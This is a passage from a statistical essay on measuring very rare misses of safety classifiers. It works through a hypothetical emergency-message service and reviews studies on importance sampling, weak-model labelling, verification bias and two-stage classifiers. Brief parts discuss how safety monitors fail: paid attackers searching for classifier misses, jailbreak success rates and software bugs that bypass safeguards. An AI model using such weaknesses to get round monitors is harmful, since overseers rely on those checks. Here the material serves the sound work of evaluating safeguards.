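The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Across the 17 combinations of model and template tested with the most votes per question, the median saving was a factor of 4.6, and one combination saved nothing. These savings may be harder to obtain in practice. The researchers left out combinations with too few failures to estimate, and they reported only settings whose 99 percent intervals contained the true rate about 99 percent of the time. Someone who does not know the true rate cannot make that check. The clearest results were for failure rates of roughly one in 1,000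 to one in 10,000, which are higher than the one in 100,000 allowed by five nines.

The message service would have trouble getting started with this method, which needs failures to learn from. With a miss rate at the limit of 0.5 percent, a first batch of 2,000 random messages would have only a 1 percent chance of containing a miss. Kim and colleagues could use up to 100,000 questions per round because a program can check arithmetic answers, but people have to label the messages.

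### Keeping the weights bounded

The learned distribution may be wrong about where failures lie, so testers usually mix it with ordinary sampling. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues do this for simulated cars and drones in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026). If a share α of the draws comes from the learned distribution and the rest from ordinary use, *P*/*Q* cannot exceed 1/(1 − α).

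If the message service drew half of its 14,200 labels at random from all messages, no label could count for more than twice as much as it would under plain random sampling. A severe message in the low band would then stand for at most 282 messages instead of 900, but the service would have fewer labels for messages near the threshold.

The upper bounds used earlier for counts of misses do not apply to weighted results, because a miss no longer counts as exactly one. Dietrich and colleagues derive a replacement:

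*upper bound* = *estimate* + √(2*V* ln(2/β) / *n*) + 7*W* ln(2/β) / (3(*n* − 1))

Here *V* is the variance of the weighted results, *W* is the largest possible weight, and 1 − β is the confidence. The bound tightens quickly when targeting reduces the variance. But even if the test finds no failures, the last term is still about 8.6*W*/*n* at 95 percent confidence, whereas the whole bound from ordinary sampling would be about 3/*n*. With half the draws targeted, *W* is 2, and the message service would need about 3.4 million labels to show that it misses at most 10 messages in 2 million. A simulator can run that many trials, but the service receives fewer messages than that in a year.

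### A failure region that the sample never reaches

Suppose the candidate misses 34 severe messages a year, of which 4 are written in slang and 30 are voicemail transcripts. The tester finds the slang misses first and designs a sample almost entirely of slang. The sample contains many misses, all with small weights, so the estimate is close to 4 and the interval around it is narrow. The candidate appears to pass, although it misses 34 severe messages a year.

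The formula is still unbiased if every transcript has some chance of selection, however small. If one test in 1,000 included a missed transcript, 999 tests would give an estimate of 4 and the other would give about 30,000, for an average of 34. That average doesn't help a service that runs only one test. The tester can't detect this error from the interval either, because the interval depends on the spread of the sampled weights, and the missed transcripts are not in the sample.

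Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show this happening with real models in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They measured how often a language model writes insecure code after extra training meant to prevent it. In one task, the model has to write code that compares two secret passwords and always takes the same time. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information about the secret.

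Their method uses two versions of the model, from before and after safety training or from earlier and later in it. At each word or word fragment, it calculates how the training changed the probabilities and pushes them in the opposite direction, producing an amplified model in which failures are common. An unlabelled scan helps choose how far to push. In the password example, 124 of 1,024 answers from the amplified model were failures. The researchers used those answers to estimate the real model's failure rate in two ways. One reweights the failures by their probability under the real model. The other measures how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes at the amplified point and extends that line back to the real model.

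For one harder programming task, the real model failed about 12 times in 100,000. None of the failing programs in the direct count appeared in the amplified sample. The reweighted estimate was 1.3 percent of the true rate, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 2.0 percent of the true rate. An auditor who saw only that interval would have been confident in a rate at least 50 times too low. Extending the line gave an estimate 1.3 times the true rate.

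The line is not a reliable fallback. For another target, the reweighted estimate was 4 percent of the true rate and the line's estimate was 12 percent of it. When the amplified sample contained nearly all the ways of failing, reweighting was usually more accurate than the line. An auditor cannot know which situation applies, because the researchers used large direct counts to measure how much of the failure region they had covered, and the method is meant to avoid such counts.

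### Failures of a text generator and misses of a classifier

Much recent work concerns models that generate text. These models choose words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, always chose the most likely next word, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74 percent of the requests harmfully at least once.

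One way to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers is to make an unsafe copy of it by adding a fixed pattern to its internal calculations. The method samples answers from the copy and weights each one by how much more or less likely the original model was to write it than the copy was. It needs access to the model's internals and another model to judge which answers are harmful.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare failures without using an unsafe copy of the model. They start many answers from the original model, pause them at intervals and group similar ones. They then duplicate answers in sparsely filled groups that may lead to a failure and drop some from crowded groups. Duplicates share the weight of the answer they came from, so the estimate stays unbiased however bad the grouping is.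 Bad grouping still wastes effort, and in their main comparison random grouping was about five times less efficient than ordinary sampling.

These are the main results of the four studies:

| Study | What varies at random | Saving over ordinary sampling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues, April | The answer | 10 to 20 times fewer answers | Mostly close to counts from 10,000 answers |
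| Kim and colleagues, May | The question, and the answers to it | Median 4.6 times, best 156 times | Standard errors of 0.3 to 5 percent |
| Reichherzer and colleagues, October | The answer | About 1,000 labels where direct counts can need hundreds of thousands | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three |
| Liu and colleagues, October | The answer | About 2 times at best in the main comparison | Best versions within 5 percent, averaged over 40 runs |

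The last accuracy figure makes the method look more reliable than it is, because estimates from individual runs varied by more than the rate they were estimating. Liu and colleagues also tested Angell and colleagues' method on three kinds of harmful request, with about 1,000 answers per run. Its average estimates were off by 31, 44 and 129 percent, compared with 14 to 26 percent for the best version of Liu and colleagues' own method.

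Most classifiers give the same answer every time they see the same message, so their misses come entirely from differences between messages. Three of the four studies are of no use for such a classifier because they hold the question fixed and vary the answer. They would be relevant if the candidate were a language model whose reasoning before each decision varied at random. The methods of Angell and colleagues and Reichherzer and colleagues also require the model to supply the exact probability of everything it writes. Nobody can calculate the probability that a member of the public will send a particular message, so the message service can use weights only if it samples from messages it has received and sets each message's chance of selection itself.

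Kim and colleagues come closer because they vary the question. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works on an actual classifier, which recognises handwritten digits. It breaks a rare failure into steps, so that a one-in-100,000 chance becomes five successive one-in-ten chances. At each step it keeps the images that seem closest to failure and generates more like them. For a failure that rare, roughly 100,000 trials can replace 10 million.

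The digit images need no new labels because a slightly altered picture of a 7 is usually still a 7, but somebody would have to read each altered message, since it may no longer describe an emergency. Wang and colleagues also use the internal calculations of Llama Guard to estimate how often attempts to get past a chatbot's safeguards succeed. They correct that estimate for failures that their measure of closeness overlooks, and they need labelled data to know what share it overlooks. For the message service, estimating that share is almost the same problem as estimating the miss rate.

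Liu and colleagues also tested the effect of broadening the definition of a failure after sampling is finished. Under the broadest new definition, estimates that reused samples aimed at the old one were about 60 percent too low, while the best versions of their own method stayed within about 2 percent. If the message service aims its sample at overdoses and later adds domestic violence to its top grade, it should expect its estimate to be too low as well. Including some messages drawn from ordinary traffic would limit the error.

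### The injury classifier of 2022

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had already faced the problem of measuring a classifier's very rare misses. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to reject any story continuation in which a character was injured. They paid people to write passages with injuries that the classifier would miss, retrained it on those examples, and repeated the process with different kinds of attack.

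To measure the result, they collected 100,033 random story continuations and had each one labelled at least twice. Of these, 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed 2, and the three retrained versions missed 3, 2 and 2. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.26 percent for two misses and 0.32 percent for three, so even with more than 200,000 labels they could not tell whether retraining had helped. All four classifiers would meet the message service's limit if its messages were like these stories, but they rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations. At that rate, the message service would have about 500,000 false alarms a year, or 250 for every real emergency.

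The researchers also estimated how often an injury would get through when the classifier filtered a story generator that keeps generating continuations until the classifier accepts one. Story openings that lead to many rejections are under-represented among accepted continuations, so they weighted each accepted continuation by the inverse of its opening's acceptance rate. The weights ranged from 1 to 100. For the final classifier, they estimated 2.2 injuries per 100,000 accepted continuations, with a 95 percent interval from 0 to 5.6.

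They calculated the interval by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling the data already collected. They warned that it was probably too narrow, because they had likely missed a few failures with high weights, and resampling cannot produce a failure that is not in the data. The weights should add up to roughly 100,000, the number of openings, so a single unseen miss with a weight of 100 would have raised the estimate more than 40-fold.

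Redwood Research later judged the project more harshly. Its *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* reports that random samples still contained failures and that the retraining had not reduced the failure rate.

### Finding a miss does not give its rate

The same project shows how searching for misses differs from estimating their rate. With a tool that suggested which words to change, paid attackers needed 13 minutes on average to find an injury that the original classifier missed, and 26 minutes for the final version. Retraining had doubled the time an attack took, with no visible effect on the random miss rate. The final classifier could reasonably be called excellent on the basis of its 2 misses in 2,447, and easy to fool on the basis of the 26 minutes, because the first figure measures how often it misses random samples and the second how long an attacker needs to find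 a miss.

At the message service, one fair example of a missed emergency can be enough to reject a candidate, however the tester found it. The tester could ask colleagues for awkward wordings, change words until the score drops, or search the archive for phrases that an earlier candidate missed. None of these methods requires selection probabilities, but someone has to check that the message is realistic and severe. If a search finds nothing, people may only have looked in the wrong places.

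Forty misses found this way, however, are consistent with either 5 or 500 misses a year in use. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the Norwegian safety-certification company DNV, explains that when testers of robots and vehicles deliberately choose risky scenarios, the share that fail is not the failure rate in operation. DNV recommends using the search to decide where to sample, then drawing cases with known probabilities and weighting the results. The message service could do this by searching for weak spots first, then giving similar messages in its archive a higher chance of selection.

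A single estimate can be imprecise even when the probabilities are known. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain a copy of a language model to produce a chosen rare output and then weight the results. For outputs with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, they report average efficiency gains of more than 800-fold over ordinary sampling. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, the estimate for a typical output rarer than one in 10 million was off by more than a factor of about 16 in one run out of 20. That is a good result for such rare outputs, but the message service needs more precision because it has to distinguish a miss rate of 0.5 percent from one of 1 percent.

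Misses that come to light in use also had an unknown chance of being found. Five misses revealed in a year by neighbours' phone calls and repeat messages would mean the candidate classifier missed about 10 people if half of all misses are found that way, or about 25 if only a fifth are.

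## Using a weaker model to choose or label the test cases

The message service could save most of its reading time by first running a weaker model over the 2 million messages. Suppose it has an older classifier, the *weak model*, that takes little compute and flags 2 percent of the messages, or 40,000. These include 1,800 of the year's 2,000 severe messages, so people who read only the flagged messages would find about one severe message in every 22, compared with one in 1,000 if they read at random. The weak model is used only for the test, and the candidate works alone once it is in use.

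The tester could use the weak model in several ways:

- People read only the messages that the weak model flags. The test then measures how often the candidate misses severe messages that the weak model catches.
- People read only the messages on which the two models disagree. The tester learns which model is right more often, but counts every shared mistake as a correct answer.
- People read nothing, and the weak model's answers serve as the reference labels. The test then measures how often the candidate agrees with the weak model.

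In each case, nobody reads a message that neither model flags, so the test excludes any severe message that both miss.

### Misses that both models make

Suppose the candidate misses 100 of the 2,000 severe messages, or 5 percent, which is ten times the limit. The weak model misses 200, including 82 of the same ones:

| Severe messages | Weak model flags | Weak model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
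| Candidate flags | 1,782 | 118 | 1,900 |
| Candidate misses | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |

A tester who has people read the weak model's flags sees only the first column, with 18 misses among 1,800 severe messages. The candidate's miss rate is 5 percent but looks like 1 percent. In general,

*apparent miss rate* = *true miss rate* × (share of the candidate's misses that the weak model catches) / (share of all severe cases that the weak model catches)

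The candidate's apparent miss rate here is 5 percent × 0.18 / 0.90, or 1 percent. If the two models made their mistakes independently, the weak model would catch 90 percent of the candidate's misses too, and the apparent rate would be correct. If the weak model also missed 95 of the candidate's 100 misses, the apparent rate would be 0.28 percent and the candidate would seem to meet the limit.

The other two shortcuts also depend on false alarms. Suppose the candidate raises 20,000 false alarms a year and the weak model raises 10,000 of the same ones. For this one candidate, the results are:

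| What people read | Messages read | Counted as severe | Counted as missed | Apparent miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| The weak model's flags | 40,000 | 1,800 | 18 | 1% |
| Disagreements only | 38,336 | 11,918 | 18 | 0.15% |
| Nothing | 0 | 40,000 | 28,218 | 71% |

Reading only the disagreements makes the candidate look best, because the 10,000 false alarms it shares with the weak model count as severe messages it caught. This method also saves hardly any reading. Using the weak model's labels makes the candidate look terrible, mostly because 28,200 harmless messages that it correctly left unflagged count as misses. If the weak model raised few false alarms, the severe messages that both models missed would have the largest effect, and the candidate would again look too good.

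### How often language models make the same mistakes

Several recent studies have measured how often models make the same errors, but none of them tested rare emergencies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. The study also scored models using another model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of less accurate models and understated that of more accurate ones, so a weak labeller tends to underrate a strong classifier.

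Shared errors also limit what a committee of models can add. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 91 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98 percent of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

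Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied language models used to judge which of two answers is better. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The correlation between the two models' misses in the invented table above is similar, at 0.55.

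The correlation between a leading model and a small open model was only 0.07. At that correlation, the candidate in the example would appear to miss 4.5 percent of severe messages, close to the true 5 percent. This is encouraging for checking a strong candidate with a much weaker model, but the open models in that comparison were right only about two-thirds of the time, and many of their mistakes were probably on test pairs that a better model would easily get right.

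*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two cheap classifiers, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with larger language models that cost 16 to 357 times as much. The models graded texts against written criteria, and the cheap and expensive ones shared far more errors than they would have if their errors were independent. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96 percent of the larger models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50 percent expected from independent errors. For the Decider, the figures were 87 and 48 percent. Some of these errors may come from the human labels, because most of the models graded more strictly than the human raters on most of the scales, and a difference in grading convention would look the same as a shared error. Still, a tester who had sent people only the items on which Jev and a larger model disagreed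 would have missed nearly all of Jev's most confident errors.

The correlation between a weak model's errors and a candidate's can therefore be negligible or very strong, depending on the task and the two models. The message service would have to measure it on its own severe messages, which requires finding some that both models missed.

### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have dealt with the same problem for decades. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal, so most patients whose true condition is known are ones the scan flagged. A miss rate calculated from these patients alone is usually too low, an error known as *verification bias*. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found this bias in 54 percent of 112 studies in major medical journals.

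Begg and Greenes devised the standard correction, which applies the share of disease among the checked patients in each group to the whole group. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate it with an invented cancer-screening programme:

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the group |
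|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan missed 5 of 55 cancers, or 9 percent. The corrected estimate is 50 of 117, or 43 percent. The method assumes that, within each group, having a biopsy is unrelated to having cancer. If the 40 patients with normal scans had biopsies because they felt ill, the correction would overstate the misses.

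The corrected miss rate also becomes erratic when the checks find few misses. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected rate would have been 23 percent. It would have been 13 percent if they had found one, and zero if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a real study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected miss rate of zero. One missed case among the patients checked would have raised that rate to 30 percent. They conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate for screening programmes, because a good screening test leaves few misses to find. The same problem applies to classifiers for safety-critical jobs.

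### The dispute over retesting disagreements

In the 1990s, researchers evaluated DNA-based tests for chlamydia, a sexually transmitted infection, by comparing them with the established method of growing the bacteria in a laboratory culture. Culture missed many infections, so when a DNA-based test correctly detected one of these, the result looked like a false positive.

Researchers therefore used a third method to retest the specimens that were positive on the new test but negative in culture. If the third method was also positive, they reclassified the specimen as infected. This practice is called *discrepant analysis*, or discrepant resolution. It can only lower the new test's apparent miss rate, because every infection that the retest adds is one that the new test caught. Infections that both the new test and the culture missed still count as healthy specimens.

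By 1998, defenders of discrepant analysis such as Green were arguing that culture was also biased, in the opposite direction, and that discrepant analysis usually estimated the false alarm rate better. Hadgu (2000) nonetheless argued in *Discrepant Analysis Is an Inappropriate and Unscientific Method* that the practice is inherently biased, and disputed the claim about false alarms in another article.

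*Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) found that neither discrepant analysis nor plain comparison with the reference is always closer to the truth. Discrepant analysis always makes the new test look better than plain comparison does, but plain comparison often makes it look worse than it is. Which error is larger depends on how the reference's mistakes are distributed, which the tester doesn't know. The defence of discrepant analysis is strongest for false alarms, where retesting corrects many real mistakes in the reference. It offers little for severe misses, because the cases that matter most are among those that both tests called negative, which it doesn't retest.

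The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) agreed with the critics. Its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) states that the agency knows of no valid way to estimate a test's accuracy by rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree, even if the third method is perfect. It also advises manufacturers who compare a new test with an imperfect one to report the result as "agreement", since two tests can agree and both be wrong. By that rule, the 71 percent in the earlier table isn't a miss rate, so it would be a mistake to compare it with the 0.5 percent limit.

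### Auditing the messages that nobody flagged

The repair is to check some of the agreements too. The FDA suggests applying the best available method to all the disagreements and to a random sample of the cases on which the two tests agree. Hawkins and colleagues work through a version of this with 3,000 invented specimens. They suppose that a perfect but expensive method checks 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. From their figures, the new test's miss rate comes out as follows:

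| Method | Estimated miss rate |
|---|---|
| Comparing the new test with the imperfect reference | 10% |
| Retesting the disagreements only | 1.4% |
| Retesting a random sample of every combination | 4.4% |

Only the last figure is unbiased. The new test misses about 90 infections, and the reference also misses 60 of them. This estimate takes 800 expensive tests. Checking specimens at random, without using the reference, would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

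The saving is that large because about two-thirds of the specimens are infected and only 400 are negative on both tests. At the message service, the weak model leaves 1.96 million messages unflagged, 200 of them severe. If people read a random 3,000 of these unflagged messages, they would find no severe ones 74 percent of the time. By the rule of three, finding none would still be compatible with about 1,950 severe messages among the unflagged, nearly as many as the service receives in a year.

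If the audit did find one severe message, that message would count as 653 severe messages in the estimate. If the candidate had also missed it, the estimated miss rate would rise from 1 percent to 27 percent. If the candidate had caught it, the estimate would fall to 0.7 percent. Either way, the estimate would be far from the true rate of 5 percent.

To show that the unflagged pile contains at most 10 severe messages, the number that the candidate may miss in a year, people would need to read about 587,000 unflagged messages without finding a severe one. Plain random sampling needed 598,000 labels, so the weak model saves only 2 percent of the work, not counting the work of reading the 40,000 messages it flagged. The saving is small because, as with the low score band, nearly all the messages are still in one pile.

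An audit can be worthwhile even when it proves nothing so strict. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used a statistical model of test answers to flag benchmark questions that might have wrong labels. Of the flagged questions, 81 percent were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3 percent of the unflagged ones. The method clearly finds bad questions, but at these rates it would miss most of them if it flagged fewer than about 3.6 percent of all questions. Calculating that threshold requires checking unflagged questions as well as flagged ones.

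### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers routinely use this kind of audit. Each side in a US lawsuit may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, and search terms or a classifier set most of them aside. In an *elusion test*, people read a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of the sample that is relevant is the elusion rate (ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from an association of e-discovery specialists). The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck fan in which the plaintiff, after a bitter dispute over missing emails, had to redo part of its search and run an elusion test.

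People who skip the test can badly underestimate how much they have missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75 percent of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20 percent. Most of the documents they found were relevant (79 percent), which may have reassured them. A tester who sees that most of a weak model's flags are real emergencies could likewise wrongly conclude that the model has missed few.

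A low elusion rate can also be misleading. Only one in 9,800 of the messages that the weak model leaves unflagged is severe, but the severe messages it misses make up a tenth of all severe messages. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that an elusion sample by itself can overestimate the share of relevant documents found, and recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well.

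The Future Society/IEEE's *Model Protocol of Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* sets a default sample of 6,000 excluded documents for checking search terms. If the message service checked a sample of that size and found no severe messages, the unflagged pile could still contain about 980. The protocol's guidelines acknowledge that when relevant documents are extremely rare, there may be no manageable sample that gives a useful answer, and the parties then need other kinds of evidence. Courts ask for a reasonable and proportionate search, so a lawyer can accept missing some relevant emails, but the message service can't accept missing a similar share of its emergencies.

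### Correcting for the labeller's error rates

If the tester knows how often the weak model errs, it seems possible to subtract the errors. Rogan and Gladen published the usual formula in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

*share of severe cases* = (*share flagged* − *false alarm rate*) / (1 − *miss rate* − *false alarm rate*)

The formula uses the labeller's miss rate and false alarm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for results that a language model has graded, with both rates estimated from a set of human labels. The weak model flags 2 percent of messages, misses 10 percent of severe ones and has a false alarm rate of 1.912 percent. From these figures, the formula correctly gives 0.1 percent as the share of messages that are severe.

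But almost all of the weak model's flags are false alarms, so a small error in the estimated false alarm rate makes the result useless. If the tester estimated the rate at 2.1 percent, the formula would give minus 2,300 severe messages a year. An estimate from 3,000 harmless messages would typically be off by about a quarter of a percentage point, which would shift the answer by about 5,700 severe messages a year.

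Such impossible results also occur in published work. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a language model to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, where people had found only three nonexistent titles, three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores were above 100 percent. For 28 of them, the entire confidence interval was above 100 percent, so sampling error alone is unlikely to explain them.

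Knowing the weak model's overall error rates precisely would still not correct for the severe messages that both it and the candidate miss. The weak model flags 18 severe messages that the candidate missed. A tester who knows that the weak model catches 90 percent of all severe messages would estimate that the candidate missed 20, or 1 percent of the year's severe messages. But the weak model catches only 18 percent of the severe messages that the candidate misses, so the true number is 100. The tester needs this 18 percent rate, and estimating it requires a fair sample of the candidate's misses, which the test lacked to begin with.

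*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes a similar assumption. Its labeller judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made the same point, but people had measured its error rates only on pairs that included an AI reviewer's comment. The paper applied those rates to pairs of comments from human reviewers, which it calls "a plausible but untested assumption". Human labels raise the same difficulty. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* explains that a tester can correct for people's known error rates only if people and the model err independently. Their errors may instead coincide, for example when both misread a bitter joke about suicide.

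*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the assumption about shared errors. People label a random sample of all the messages, the model labels everything, and the tester combines the two. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives one version:

*estimate* = *human average in the sample* + λ × (*model average over everything* − *model average in the sample*)

The tester chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the random sample contains too few of the messages that the model flags, the second term corrects for this. If the model is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate depends on the human labels alone. A bad model can therefore waste effort, but it doesn't bias the result much in a large sample.

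The gain from using the weak model's labels depends on how well they predict the human labels. For the message service, the relevant human label is "severe, and the candidate missed it", which applies to 100 messages. The weak model would apply it to 28,218 messages, and 18 of those labels would be correct. The correlation between the two sets of labels is about 0.01, so using the weak model would reduce the variance of the estimate by only about 0.01 percent. The service would have to label practically as many messages as it would without the weak model.

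No correction can recover a kind of severe message that the weak model never flags. If it flags no voicemail transcripts, for example, its miss rate for transcripts is 100 percent and its false alarm rate is zero, so Rogan and Gladen's formula divides zero by zero. Prediction-powered inference can still count severe transcripts, but only those that people find in the random sample.

Lambros and Wilson (2026) handled this sensibly in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They used three language models to sort 6,639 reported incidents into 20 kinds of AI security risk, then corrected the counts for the models' errors before combining them with an expert vote. For three of the risks, they could not estimate what share of the incidents the models had found, so they ranked those risks by the expert vote alone.

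### Where a weak model helps

Using a weak model is a good way to find severe cases for a veto set. To collect 100 of them, people would need to read about 100,000 random messages but only about 2,200 flagged by the weak model. The resulting set will lack the kinds of message that the weak model misses, so the service should add cases from other sources, such as emergencies it learned of when a neighbour phoned. As with any chosen set, the service can use it to reject a candidate but not to estimate a miss rate.

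The weak model can also provide enough evidence to reject a candidate without a veto set. In the example, people could read the 28,218 messages that the weak model flagged and the candidate did not. This would take about 470 hours, and they would find 18 severe messages. A candidate exactly at the limit misses 10 a year on average, and would miss 18 or more in only about 1.4 percent of years. The tester doesn't need to know how many severe messages both models missed, because these could only strengthen the case for rejection. If people had found only three severe messages, the verdict would have been *not enough evidence*.

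People have to confirm each of these misses without seeing either model's output. In the study of invented catalogue titles, the labelling form showed the language model's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this biases people's answers towards it. Lambros and Wilson's reviewer recorded a judgement from the incident's text alone before seeing the models' votes.

The weak model's scores can also guide a weighted sample like those in the previous section, as long as every message has a known chance of selection. This may work better than using the candidate's own scores, which help least with the messages it misjudges most badly. For this purpose, a model that makes different mistakes from the candidate is more useful than an accurate one. Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation between leading models and small open ones, which favours pairing a strong candidate with a much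 weaker model, but the service should check that this holds on its own severe messages before relying on it.

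## Using a cheap model as the first stage of the deployed classifier

A weak model can also stay in use after the test. Many deployed systems run a cheap *first-stage model* on every input and pass only the suspicious ones to a stronger, more expensive classifier. The candidate is then the pair of models, each with its own fixed threshold.

A severe message that the cheap model drops never reaches the stronger one, so the pair catches only the messages that both models flag:

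*catch rate of the pair* = *cheap model's catch rate* × *stronger model's catch rate on the messages it receives*

If the cheap model catches 99.8 percent of severe messages and the stronger model catches 99.7 percent of those it receives, the pair catches 99.5 percent. That just meets the message service's limit of 0.5 percent missed. When miss rates are this small, the combined rate nearly equals their sum, here 0.2 plus 0.3 percent.

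The railway detectors described earlier reported an obstacle if either part raised an alarm, whereas a two-stage classifier flags a message only if both models flag it. Errors that both parts share are therefore dangerous in the railway detectors but add no misses in a two-stage classifier. If each model alone misses 0.3 percent of severe messages, the pair misses 0.3 percent when they miss the same messages and 0.6 percent when they miss different ones.

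The pair will miss at least as many messages as the stronger model would alone at the same threshold. The main reason to add a first stage is to save money, and for the message service the saving may be too small to justify it. Suppose the stronger model costs one cent per message and the cheap one a tenth of a cent. Running the stronger model on all 2 million messages would cost $20,000 a year. If the cheap model sends 10 percent of them to the stronger model, the pair costs $4,000. But a cheap model that drops 0.2 percent of severe messages loses four a year, and two of those senders get no help. Few managers would accept that to save $16,000. If both models cost a hundred times as much, the saving would be $1.6 million, and the service might prevent more harm by spending that money elsewhere.

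### Testing the pair as a whole

The service could give each model its own limit and test the two separately. With no misses allowed and 95 percent confidence, these are the numbers of severe messages it would need:

| Limit for the cheap model | Limit for the stronger model | Messages to test the cheap model | Messages to test the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 2,995 | 748 |
| 0.2% | 0.3% | 1,497 | 998 |
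| 0.25% | 0.25% | 1,197 | 1,197 |
| 0.3% | 0.2% | 998 | 1,497 |

Testing the pair as a whole takes only 598 severe messages, or three and a half months' worth. Testing each model separately, with the limit split into 0.2 and 0.3 percent, takes 1,497, or nine months' worth, even if the service uses the same messages for both tests. It can reuse them provided that it tests the stronger model only on messages that the cheap one passed on.

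Testing the two models separately also rejects more good candidates. Suppose the cheap model misses 0.04 percent of severe messages and the stronger one misses 0.06 percent of those it receives. Together they miss 0.1 percent, a fifth of the limit. The pair has a 55 percent chance of passing a single combined test but only a 30 percent chance of passing both separate tests. The service gains little from the extra strictness, because it doesn't matter to the sender which model missed the message.

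Testing the whole system also covers the software that connects the models. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which describes two-stage classifiers at the AI company Anthropic, reports that bugs in the surrounding software can create ways around the safeguards, however good the classifiers are. Testing each model separately would miss a fault that stops messages flagged by the cheap model from reaching the stronger one.

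Separate limits are worth the extra messages if the service expects to replace one model often and keep the other. Otherwise, the service can set one limit for the pair and record which model caused each miss, to learn which one to improve.

### Why a first stage may raise many false alarms

When the cheap model flags a harmless message, the only consequence is one more run of the stronger model. Nobody has to read the message unless the stronger model flags it too. The cheap model can therefore have a much lower threshold than a classifier used alone.

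The weak model in the previous section flags 2 percent of messages and misses 10 percent of the severe ones. As a first stage at that threshold, it would lose 200 severe messages a year, but the limit for the whole system is 10. If a lower threshold made it pass on 10 percent of messages and drop only 4 severe ones a year, it would be a sound first stage, even though about 99 in 100 of its flags would be false alarms.

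The service should judge a first-stage model by the share of severe messages it drops at the threshold used in deployment. When Cunningham and colleagues compared candidate first-stage models with stronger ones, they set every model to flag 0.1 percent of a public collection of chatbot conversations. That is a fair way to compare models that make the final decision, but the first stage they eventually deployed sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the next stage, so it catches more than the comparison suggests.

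Lowering the threshold won't fix some models. If the cheap model gives voicemail transcripts a score near zero, the service would have to send almost everything to the next stage to catch them.

Lowering the first-stage threshold is usually a cheaper way to reduce misses than lowering the stronger model's threshold. Passing another 200,000 messages to the stronger model costs $2,000 at one cent each. If the stronger model raised 20,000 more false alarms, staff would spend about 1,700 hours reading them. The split above therefore gives the cheap model the smaller share of the misses.

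### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

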